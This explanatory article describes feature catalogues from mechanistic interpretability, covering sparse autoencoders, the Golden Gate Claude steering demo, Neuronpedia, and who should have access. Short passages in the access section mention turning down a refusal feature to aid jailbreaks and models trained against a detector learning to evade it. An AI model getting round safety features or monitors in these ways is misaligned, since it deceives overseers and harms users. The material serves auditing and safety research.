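# Catalogues of model features and their use in auditing and editing AI models without retraining

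## What model features are and what it means to edit one

A feature catalogue is a searchable collection of an AI model's internal units. Each entry gives one unit a short label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in computer code", and records which inputs make it respond and how the model's output changes when someone alters the unit. People who build catalogues hope that an auditor could search one for the cause of a model's bad behaviour, and that a developer could then correct that cause directly instead of retraining the model.

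The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research in which researchers try to work out how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers design only the training process and, in almost all cases, do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

### Weights, activations, layers and neurons

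A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It multiplies and adds these numbers through many stages to calculate a probability for every token that could come next.

A model's calculations involve two kinds of numbers, called weights and activations. Training sets the weights, of which a large model has many billions, and they then stay the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate results of a calculation, so they change with the input and last only until the calculation ends. The file in which a company stores its model therefore contains weights but no activations.

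Engineers call the stages layers. Each layer takes in the activations that earlier layers produced and computes new ones. Neurons do much of this computation. In the simplest version, a neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. This cut-off at zero is called ReLU. With its weights fixed at 3 and −1, a neuron turns the inputs 2 and 1 into an activation of 5, and the inputs 1 and 4 into an activation of 0.

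A feature is usually a direction in the space of a model's activations that someone claims stands for one concept. A list of 4,000 activations is a vector in a 4,000-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed ratio between the activations, such as three parts of neuron 12 to one part of neuron 700. A single neuron is the simplest kind of direction. Many of the best-known features are directions in the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token to which every layer adds its results.

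### Why single neurons seemed unusable

A model's neurons would be the obvious things to catalogue, since anyone with its weights can list them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes how convenient it would be if each neuron in an image classifier fired only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Early interpretability researchers studied neurons one at a time, partly in homage to the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience.

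*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* traces the difficulty of interpreting single neurons to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues reported that single neurons in vision models were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. One neuron in the vision model Inception v1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A catalogue entry for the language model's neuron would be hard to label, and a developer who turned the neuron down to suppress one of the four things would probably disturb how the model handles the other three.

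The superposition hypothesis is a proposed explanation for polysemanticity. It holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, spread over many neurons. A two-dimensional space has room for only two perpendicular directions, but two neurons can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is present, it produces negative values along the other two directions, and a ReLU turns these into zero. When two features are present at equal strength, each reads at half its true value, and when all three are, they cancel out completely. The scheme therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present in any one input. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for far more directions that are nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can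 learn to store features this way when the useful features are sparse in the training data.

Superposition can't be the only cause of polysemantic neurons, though. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the token after A perfectly and otherwise spreads its prediction evenly over three tokens, for an average loss (a measure of prediction error) of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always spreads its prediction over two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Because training reduces loss, it favours the polysemantic neuron, even though this model has no superposition.

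For some years, most researchers in the field responded to results like these by looking for units other than neurons, but some now argue that neurons can be interpreted after all.

### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions, and there are more of them than neurons, someone has to find them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model itself alone. An SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list:

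$$x = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + \text{error}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations at one place in the model for one token, and $b$ is a list that is the same for every input. Each $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, which is fixed after the SAE is trained, and $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in this input. The reconstruction error is the part of $x$ that the sum does not reproduce.

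The encoder first computes a strength for each feature, much as a neuron would, $f_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$, where $w_i$ is a list of learned encoder weights and $c_i$ is a learned offset. In a well-trained SAE, most of the sums inside the ReLU are negative, so most strengths are zero. The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to $b$ to get the reconstruction, $\hat{x}$.

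With more directions than numbers in $x$, there are endlessly many ways to write $x$ as a sum, and sparsity is what narrows them down. The training loss combines both demands:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes feature strength, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researchers choose. A high $\lambda$ yields short, readable lists of features but poor reconstructions, and a low $\lambda$ does the opposite. The formula assumes directions of length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Training doesn't specify which concepts the SAE should find, and the features are labelled afterwards.

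An invented example with three activations and five features shows the arithmetic. Let $x$ be (3.2, 3.9, 4.0) and $b$ be (1, 1, 0). Suppose the encoder gives the strengths 2, 5, 0, 0 and 0, and the two active features have the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Then

$$\hat{x} = (1, 1, 0) + 2\,(1, 0, 0) + 5\,(0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4, 4)$$

and the error is (0.2, −0.1, 0). The squared error is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. At a price of 0.4 the charge for strength is 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, so the loss is 2.85. A strength of 2.2 for feature 1 would reproduce the first number exactly, but the loss would rise to 2.89, because the extra strength costs more than the better fit saves.

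So this form of the loss pushes strengths below their accurate values, an effect called shrinkage. Newer SAEs are mostly trained with a penalty on the number of active features instead. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, replace the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which keeps a strength unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) lists JumpReLU and BatchTopK as the two state-of-the-art designs.

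The lists have grown from hundreds of features to millions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on a model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model, with lists of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. About 65% of the features in the longest list were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

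The error term, the part of a model's activations that the features fail to reconstruct, deserves more attention than it usually gets. Templeton and colleagues' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations, which leaves up to 35% outside the features. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE. GPT-4's text prediction dropped to the level of a model trained with 10% of its compute. The variance explained also doesn't fully measure how much a reconstruction preserves of what the model needs. In later SAEs that He and colleagues trained on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, using about 160 active features per token instead of about 80 hardly changed the share of variance explained, but it generally brought the model's predictions closer to normal.

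### The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration

In the longest of the Sonnet lists, Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Essentially all the passages that activated it most strongly referred to the bridge. It also activated on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and on pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the SAE on text alone. Similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks activated it more weakly.

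Evidence of that sort shows what a feature responds to, but not whether the feature affects what the model does. To test this, the team split the activation at every token into reconstruction and error, held the bridge feature at ten times its highest observed strength, left the error unchanged, and let the later layers run on the altered activations. In the invented example above, holding feature 1 at 20 instead of 2 would turn (3.2, 3.9, 4.0) into (21.2, 3.9, 4.0). With the real feature held this way, Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

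Editing can lower a feature's value as well as raise it. When the team held a code-error feature at a large negative value, Sonnet predicted the output that a faulty program would have given without its bug. Interesting effects typically required values outside the range the team had seen in ordinary text, but values about a hundred times the maximum usually produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

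For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public use a version of Claude with the bridge feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would tell a user who asked how to spend $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and when asked for a love story, it would write one about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. According to Willison's blog post, also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, the model's top suggestion for a pet pelican's name was "Golden Gate".

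The intervention altered Sonnet's activations during each run but not its weights, so removing it restored the original model. Anthropic stressed that it had neither added an instruction to the prompt nor fine-tuned the model, and called the change "precise, surgical". That describes the operation fairly, since it adjusted one feature out of millions, but it fits the results less well because the bridge came up in answers where it was irrelevant.

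### Activation edits, weight edits and retraining

The demonstration was an activation edit, also called steering. To change a model's behavior, a developer can also make a weight edit or retrain the model on data. A weight edit is a lasting, targeted change to some of the weights without a new training run.

| | What changes | How long it lasts | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation edit | Activations, while the model runs | Only while someone keeps applying it | A little extra arithmetic for every token, plus the search for the right direction |
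| Weight edit | A chosen set of weights | Until someone changes those weights again | A comparatively small calculation, plus the search for the right weights |
| Retraining | Potentially every weight | Until someone changes the weights again | Data, a training run and a new round of testing |

An activation edit takes little compute to run, but if its direction comes from an SAE, somebody has to train the SAE first. Sharkey et al. note that an SAE for one layer typically has more parameters than the layer itself. He et al. used 14 data-centre GPUs for their SAE suite, and the largest model it covers has only about 8 billion parameters. Once an SAE is trained, its features can be used for any number of edits.

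A weight edit is saved in the model file, so everyone who copies the file gets the corrected version. An activation edit, such as the Golden Gate one, is applied by the software that runs the model, so anyone who runs the same weights without that software gets the old behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues cite ROME, a 2022 method for rewriting single facts, as early progress on weight edits, and also mention later work that found flaws in it.

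Retraining can mean anything from a short fine-tuning run to training on the scale of the original. In each case the developer supplies examples of good outputs, or a score for outputs, and gradient descent repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to improve the results. Retraining is by far the most common way to fix a model. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* counts it among the "blunt instruments" of current AI development. Goodfire's business is interpretability, so it has an interest in criticizing retraining, but it also has a real argument.

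Retraining specifies which outputs the developer wants on a set of inputs but not which mechanism should change, and many different internal changes can produce the same outputs. Suppose a model flatters its users and the developer trains it on blunt, honest replies. Training might weaken whatever produced the flattery, or it might leave that in place and add a tendency to be blunt in conversations that resemble the training examples. The scores on those examples would look the same either way. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that existing fine-tuning mostly makes shallow changes to mechanisms that are already there. This would explain why others have found it cheap to undo the training that makes models refuse harmful requests.

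Models also learn more from training examples than the developer intends. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a model that trains on mathematics written in pirate-speak and gets better at mathematics, but also learns to talk like a pirate. When Goodfire broke down one such training update by SAE feature, it found that the update also strengthened features for encouraging language and for transitional phrases that begin with "So". The company calls this kind of learning "all-or-nothing".

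Goodfire concedes that a developer could solve the pirate problem with better data, by pairing pirate and plain solutions to the same exercises. That only works for side lessons that somebody has anticipated, and OpenAI's pre-release process failed to stop an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Knowing which direction carries the unwanted lesson is also not enough. According to Goodfire, simply blocking the pirate directions during training fails because the model learns pirate-speak in another way, though the company says that other algorithms avoid this problem.

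## Who proposes feature catalogues, what exists, and who should have access

Several organizations, including Goodfire, hope developers will find a model's faults in its internal features and fix them there. Few of these organizations call for a catalogue of features. Most call for more interpretability in general, and the clearest requests for shared, searchable collections of features come from the people who build such collections.

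### What the proponents ask for

The best-known appeal comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he hopes for a "brain scan" that would very probably catch a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems, and scan it again. Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei bets that a scan that works even on very advanced models is five to ten years away, and he worries that such models will arrive sooner.

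Lists of features are an early part of this plan. But Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the longest list for Claude 3 Sonnet covers only about 3% of what a complete one would. He also asks what anyone would do with a complete list, and concedes that having one is not enough to make a model safer. He asks rival companies to spend more on interpretability and scientists from other fields to join in. He also wants governments to make companies disclose their safety practices and to use export controls on chips to gain time, but he doesn't ask anyone to publish features.

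Goodfire emphasizes editing more. Its 2025 essay on optimism describes tools that would trace an unwanted behaviour to the responsible parts of the model and its training data, and would let developers modify or remove specific features. Goodfire's later plan, which it calls intentional design, uses labelled features during training instead of afterwards. The developer would break down each update by feature, as in the pirate example, and decide which changes to keep. The company imagines giving that decision to a language model, which would check what the model being trained learns from each example against written principles.

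This plan needs something close to a catalogue, because a language model can't choose sensibly between unlabelled directions. But the catalogue would have to be updated as the model trains. Goodfire says the meanings of a model's components drift during training, and calls this perhaps its most challenging technical problem.

*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends that the US government fund interpretability research through grants, prizes and tax credits. It also recommends that federal agencies sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups to probe systems meant for high-stakes use, and that agencies prefer more interpretable systems when they buy AI. The memo acknowledges that this preference requires a ranking of companies' interpretability efforts, which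 would be hard to define today, and suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology start work on metrics. It doesn't propose a catalogue. If a future ranking gave credit for catalogues, the number of entries would be a bad measure, because a company could score well with millions of badly labelled ones.

The most detailed proposal is *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026), a research agenda from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. It starts with the example of a family doctor who uses a model for advice about patients and suspects that an answer is wrong. The doctor asks which factors the model used. A second model, trained to answer questions about the first one's activations, lists heart condition, age and, to some extent, hair colour. The doctor objects that hair colour should not matter.

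A software agent then turns the objection into the question "Is hair color influencing the decision?", with "No" as the required answer. The system runs gradient descent through the second model to find changes to the first model's weights that produce this answer, then tests for side effects. This method is a cross between a weight edit and retraining, because it targets something inside the model but finds the change the way training does.

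Barez wants these corrections to be permanent, so that each improves the model for all later patients. He acknowledges that permanent changes can compound, and he relies on testing to catch the bad ones. One of his examples shows how much depends on the expert's judgment. A patient with a cough and shortness of breath has just taken a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. Barez faults the model for neglecting jet lag. But jet lag doesn't normally cause shortness of breath, and many doctors would worry first about a blood clot in the lung, which long flights make more likely. Making this correction permanent would have made the model worse for later patients.

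Labelled SAE features appear in the agenda as one tool among many for finding the components behind an answer, and as a baseline to test whether a static list would do as well as the full system. Barez prefers graphs of how concepts combine, because a flat list loses those relations. He proposes publishing the record of questions and required answers rather than a catalogue of features. Twenty experts could each correct their own copy of a model, pool their records and use them to train its successors. This catalogue of faults would have one clear advantage over a catalogue of features, because a question about hair colour makes sense for any medical model, whereas feature 92,464 of a particular SAE exists only in that SAE.

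*Announcing Neuronpedia*, the launch post for a website where anyone can look up features, comes closest to explicitly calling for a feature catalogue. It envisages researchers and laboratories publishing their SAEs and Neuronpedia hosting them, so that each group doesn't have to build its own servers and viewers. The post also acknowledges that the site's automatic labels, which GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote, were "not currently amazing".

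### Catalogues that exist

Public catalogues existed before researchers began using SAEs to interpret language models. In 2020 OpenAI launched Microscope, which showed images that strongly activated the neurons of eight vision models and mostly left visitors to work out what each neuron meant. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia, the main public catalogue today. Its funders include Anthropic, whose researchers also publish tools there. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes it as a public database and a set of free tools, and its code has been open source since March 2025.

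| Catalogue | Models | Units | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, features and other vectors | Open-weight language models | 50 million searchable | Labels, example texts, effects on the next token |
| Neuronpedia, neurons | 10 language models | 8.6 million | Example texts, labels from the community |
| Neuronpedia, attention heads | 37 language models | Over 36,000 | What each head attends to |
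| Public neuron text dataset | Llama-3-8B | 458,752 neurons | 32 text snippets per neuron |
| Public neuron descriptions | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 458,752 neurons | A written description of each neuron |
| Public persona library | One language model | 442,368 neurons | Replies to "Who are you?" with the neuron pushed up and down |

*Exploring Llama-3-8B MLP Neurons* introduced a dataset of more than 14 million snippets but no explanations. Users have to read a neuron's 32 snippets and form their own view of what it does, much as Microscope's visitors did.

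A catalogue's size is a poor measure of how much of it has been explained. A November 2026 post on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announces 8.6 million neurons for nine models (the documentation now gives ten) and 1.3 million explanations from the community. Even if each explanation describes a different neuron, they cover only about 15% of the neurons. Size is also a poor basis for comparing neuron catalogues with feature catalogues. A model has a fixed number of neurons, so a catalogue can include them all, but the number of features depends on the size researchers chose for the SAE.

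Google DeepMind built Gemma Scope 2 for outsiders to use, and it is the largest such contribution from a laboratory in recent years. It covers Gemma 3, a family of models with public weights, and consists of SAEs and transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from its input, so its features describe a step of the computation and not just the result. Neuronpedia hosts the collection and lists all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each as a base model and as a version that Google trained to follow instructions. The two versions have different weights, so a feature found in one may not behave the same way in the other.

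The persona library, which dates from October 2026, records the effects of changing a model's neurons, whereas most catalogues begin with the texts that activate a unit. Its makers pushed each neuron of a language model up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, and another 35,074 replies were off topic. Visitors can look up any neuron and read the replies in full. The library covers only the effect on this one question, and a neuron that matters a great deal for arithmetic could easily leave the answer unchanged.

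All these language models have weights that anyone can download. Neuronpedia's list of 40 models includes no version of Claude or Gemini, and its only OpenAI models are GPT-2, gpt-oss-20b and a small research model, not the models behind ChatGPT. Auditors will therefore not find the most widely used AI systems in a public catalogue.

Public tools can also disappear. In September 2024 Goodfire opened a demonstration site where people could chat with Llama-3-8B while turning its features up and down. Three months later it added Ember, a paid service that Goodfire calls the first hosted interpretability API (an interface that lets other people's programs use a service). Ember let developers search and steer the features of two Llama models, one with 70 billion parameters. A February 2026 notice on Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* states that the company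 has deprecated both the demonstration and the API, without giving a reason. A third-party directory, API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, reports that the company is consolidating its interpretability work into a platform called Silico, which may explain the decision.

The features remained available because Balsam, McGrath and colleagues (2025) had already released the SAEs in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Neuronpedia still lists the one for the 70-billion-parameter model. Anyone whose audit depended on Ember would have had to switch to other software, but could have kept using the same features.

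The newest tools on Neuronpedia rely less on a fixed list. One of them, the Natural Language Autoencoder, translates a model's activations into plain English. Like the second model in the Oxford agenda, it produces a description when someone needs one instead of looking it up in a catalogue, so it can describe a combination of concepts that no single entry covers. The drawback for auditors is that nobody has tested a new description, whereas a catalogue entry can accumulate tests and corrections.

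### What an entry contains

The following entry from Neuronpedia describes a feature in Gemma 2B, an early model in the Gemma family.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Label | "discussions about personality types and their traits" |
| Source of the label | GPT-4o mini, from pairs of tokens and activations; started by a bot |
| Place in the model | Residual stream, after the layer numbered 10 |
| SAE | Standard ReLU design with 16,384 features |
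| Training text of the SAE | A collection of web text, in stretches of 1,024 tokens |
| Text searched for examples | 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each |
| Neuron alignment | Position 50: +0.31; position 998: +0.07; position 1,842: +0.07 |

The label is the only field most people will read, and it is the least certain. A program automatically prompted a cheap language model to write it from some tokens and how strongly the feature responded to them. The other fields record how the SAE and the entry were built, which matters to an auditor because it limits what the examples can show. The passages total about 3.1 million tokens of web text, so a feature that responds mainly to private medical records or long conversations might look inactive or seem to represent something else.

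Neuron alignment shows how much of the feature's decoder direction lies along single positions in the residual stream. Position 50 has the largest share, 1.2%, and the next two have 0.3% each. More than 98% of the direction is spread over other positions. This spread is expected under the superposition hypothesis, and it gives someone who looked at the positions one at a time little chance of noticing the feature.

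Entries also describe a feature's effect on the model's output by listing the tokens whose logits it raises or lowers most. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. People usually calculate these lists by multiplying the feature's direction by the model's final weights. This method is fast, but it ignores what the layers in between do with the feature.

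An entry for a Gemma 3 feature shows why an auditor should read the lists of promoted and suppressed tokens along with the label. Neuronpedia labels the feature "documentation links and related topics". The tokens it promotes include "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation", but "documentation" is among the tokens it suppresses most. This makes sense if the feature responds to the word "documentation" and helps predict what comes next, such as the headings of a software manual. A developer who relied on the label alone might turn the feature up to make a model mention its documentation more often, and could make it do so less often.

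The same entry gives an activation density of 0.006%, meaning the feature is active on about 60 tokens per million. It would be active on fewer than 200 tokens in a sample of 3.1 million. The entry stores no examples, so a visitor can't check the label against any text without running the model.

Nobody appears to edit the labels for consistency. On Neuronpedia, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled one feature of Llama-3.1-8B "Personal experiences". After a visitor requested another label, OpenAI's o4-mini described the same feature as first-person statements, such as those with "I", "my" and "we". The two labels overlap, but only the first fits a sentence like "She told them about her childhood in Leeds." In another entry, the label field contains the labelling model's working notes, which go through several guesses about a feature that responds to "me" and "self" before settling on one.

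### Public, auditors only, or internal

The question of who should have access is largely settled for models with public weights, because anyone with enough computing power can train an SAE and publish the features. Claude's weights are not public, so only Anthropic can list its features, unless it gives someone else access. A company with a private model can publish its catalogue, show it to chosen auditors or keep it to itself.

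Publishing a catalogue lets outsiders find mistakes like the ones above, which the makers of a catalogue with millions of entries are unlikely to find alone. It also saves other groups from having to train their own SAEs, and Neuronpedia's visitors don't need a GPU. After the site's code became public, the team reported on Neuronpedia's blog that it had built a prototype "safety dashboard" by making a few changes to the steering page. The dashboard is for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

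A published catalogue of a closed model would be more useful to outsiders if they could also measure and change the model's features. With only labels and example texts, they would learn what the company thinks it has found. They would have to run new text through the model and measure a feature to test its label, and change the feature to test its effect. A company could allow both through an API without releasing its weights, as Ember did for its Llama models.

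That kind of access also makes misuse a serious concern. Goodfire reported that turning up a model's refusal feature during a jailbreak attempt made the model harder to jailbreak, and someone with the same access could presumably turn the feature down. Before releasing Ember, Goodfire therefore removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and invited safety researchers to apply for access to them. This offered limited protection for a Llama model, since a determined person could download the weights and train another SAE. The filter would be much harder to get around for a closed model. A list of labels with no way to change the features seems far less dangerous, although an attacker might still use it to work out where to look.

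Filtering hinders auditors, however, because the features a company removes are the ones an auditor most wants to examine. This is a good reason to give auditors a separate tier of access, but a weaker reason to let the company run that tier, as Goodfire did when it evaluated the requests itself.

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep feature catalogues private. Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations of decisions, and tells competitors who dislike this to invest in it too. This competition may well speed up research, but a company that sells its understanding of its models has little reason to give its catalogue away.

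Auditors can work under confidentiality rules, which addresses most of this worry. Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send prompts and read outputs are badly placed to find a model's problems. Access to weights and activations lets them mount stronger attacks, fine-tune the model and study its mechanisms, and the paper discusses technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator could search an internal catalogue, run new tests on its entries and report the findings without taking the features outside the company. The public would have to trust the evaluator, who would depend on the company for access.

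Goodfire's plans for training raise a problem for auditing. When developers naively train a model to satisfy a detector of unwanted behaviour, the model can learn to evade the detector while keeping the behaviour. A company that uses its catalogue in training might likewise make it less reliable for testing the model. Goodfire reports that it has found ways to avoid this in its own experiments, and also suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. If that suggestion is right, auditors should have some features that the company never sees, because the company's catalogue alone would be a weaker test than it appears.

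A laboratory could also release a small "analog" model, trained in much the same way as its flagship, and publish a full catalogue of the small model's features. Outsiders could then test the laboratory's labelling methods and perhaps find problems that its training tends to cause. They could not use the catalogue to look up the flagship's features, because the two models would have different weights and feature directions. They would also miss any fault that appears only in large models.

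Keeping the catalogue internal is the easiest option, and a laboratory can still examine features before a release. The best argument for it may be cost. One team reported that automatic descriptions cost about $0.046 per neuron, or about $21,000 for all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At that price, labelling 30 million features would cost about $1.4 million, and labelling the billion concepts that Amodei suspects exist would cost $46 million. These figures are rough because labelling models and their prices change, and they exclude the cost of training the SAEs and any testing of the labels.

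A company that releases several versions a year might have to pay much of this again each time, and more if it has to make every edition suitable for outsiders. The problem would be worse under the Oxford agenda, because each expert correction would change the weights and could put some entries out of date. Researchers can measure how fast a catalogue goes out of date by checking old labels on the new version, and that rate should determine how often anyone pays for a new one.

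Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act requires developers to list a model's features. SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish the safety frameworks they follow, and the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document details such as architecture and training data. Some laws do require explanations of individual decisions, and Amodei gives mortgage assessments as an example, but a lender with a complete catalogue of its model's features could still be unable to tell an applicant why the model turned her down. Amodei thinks it is too early to require model scans because it isn't clear what such a law should ask companies to do. He prefers requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. The Federation of American Scientists memo says disclosure could help but probably wouldn't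 be enough to rank companies.

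## Choosing what to catalogue: neurons, learned features or labelled directions

Anyone who builds a catalogue first has to decide whether to list the model's own neurons, the features that an SAE learns, or directions that researchers calculate from labelled examples of a concept they chose in advance. Reversing this decision takes a lot of work, because researchers can't simply transfer the labels and test results for neurons to SAE features.

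An ideal unit would be stable, meaning that a second team cataloguing the same model would also find it. Together, the units would cover most of what the model does. They would also be parts of the model's own calculation. A list can describe activations accurately without matching any step the model takes. Neither neurons, learned features nor labelled directions meet all of these standards.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

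An SAE's features depend on how it was trained. A larger SAE often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found this with a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger SAE had three features instead: one mainly for the letters, one mainly for the digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text.

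Splitting can be informative, because few people would have thought to separate base64 strings by what they encode. But it means the number of entries in a catalogue is not the number of concepts in the model. A developer who searches for "base64" and turns off the top result may leave two other features working.

Feature absorption is harder to notice because the catalogue entry looks correct. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) described it in features that detect a word's first letter. One feature seemed to represent "starts with S" but failed to fire on certain words that start with S, such as "short". A separate feature for "short" encoded its first letter instead.

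The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" as (0, 1), so that "short" produces the activations (1, 1) and "snake" produces (1, 0). An SAE with these two directions needs both features at strength 1 to reproduce "short", and the penalty is 2λ. If the second direction is instead (0.71, 0.71), that feature alone reproduces (1, 1) at a strength of 1.41, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The "starts with S" feature must then not activate on "short", which encoder weights of 1 and −1 achieve. Both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favours the second, even though its "starts with S" feature misses "short". A penalty on the number of active features also favours the second version, because it uses one active feature for "short" instead of two.

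An auditor could encounter the same gap in a feature for lying to users. If a narrower feature for lying about refunds had absorbed part of it, searching past conversations with the general feature would miss the refund cases. The entry's example texts wouldn't reveal this, since they show only where the feature is active. Chanin and colleagues found that changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not solve the problem. Two years later, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists splitting and absorption among the drawbacks of learned features.

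In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues tested whether a large enough SAE would find a model's "canonical" features, meaning a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further.

To test completeness, they moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace similar features in the small SAE, but others improved its reconstructions by adding information it had missed. They also trained a second SAE on the larger SAE's decoder directions to see whether its features could be broken down. Many split into interpretable parts. For example, a feature for Einstein was split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

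Small SAEs therefore leave things out, while large ones contain features that combine simpler ones. The paper recommends looking for another method or choosing a size that suits the task. That is sensible for a researcher with one task, but someone building a catalogue doesn't know what future auditors will search for. Publishing features from SAEs of several sizes would help, but someone would have to write and test many more labels.

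Even two SAEs of the same size can learn different features, because training starts from random numbers, which a "seed" determines. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that changing only the seed changes many of the features. They trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, matched features with similar directions, and found that only about 30% recurred across seeds. The pattern held in several layers of three models. SAEs that used the older strength penalty were more stable than those that used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. BatchTopK, one of the current state-of-the-art designs, is a variant of TopK.

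Leask and colleagues' results suggest that there is no fixed pool of features to count, because a feature in one SAE can be a compound or a fragment of features in another. If two SAEs did draw their features at random from one fixed pool, its size could be estimated the way ecologists estimate an animal population, by marking one catch and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second. That method would give a pool of about 437,000 features (131,000 divided by the overlap of 0.3). Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up activations and not as a full list of what the model uses.

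When Anthropic published its features for Claude 3 Sonnet, its researchers said they had no estimate of how many features exist "or how we'd know we got all of them" (Axios, *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain*, 2024). They added that finding all of them might take more computing power than training the model had. A catalogue can still contain every feature of a particular SAE, but this is a much weaker form of completeness than containing every feature of the model.

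An SAE may also learn features that the model doesn't compute with, because SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction of activations regardless of what the model does with them next. Researchers have found interpretable-looking features even in untrained networks with random weights, possibly because text has a sparse structure that a random network largely preserves. Some features in trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but the usual summary scores for an SAE often can't show whether it has found them.

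*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a primer from the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how these problems disappointed researchers. Different teams mapped the same model differently, and a feature that supposedly represented "God" could turn out to fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

### Neurons

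A catalogue of neurons does not depend on an SAE's random seed or size, so two teams with the same weights will always list the same neurons. Neither team has to train an SAE or accept a reconstruction error. Researchers turned away from neurons because single neurons seemed unreadable and because any one behaviour seemed to involve too many of them. Arora and colleagues address the second objection.

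They argue that earlier comparisons measured neurons in the wrong place. Most neurons in a language model sit in blocks called MLPs. Each block computes its neurons' activations and then mixes them, through another set of weights, into a shorter list of outputs. Earlier studies treated these outputs as the neurons. A nonlinear function, similar to the ReLU, acts separately on each neuron before the mixing but not on each output afterwards. This makes training more likely to align meaningful quantities with single neurons than with single outputs.

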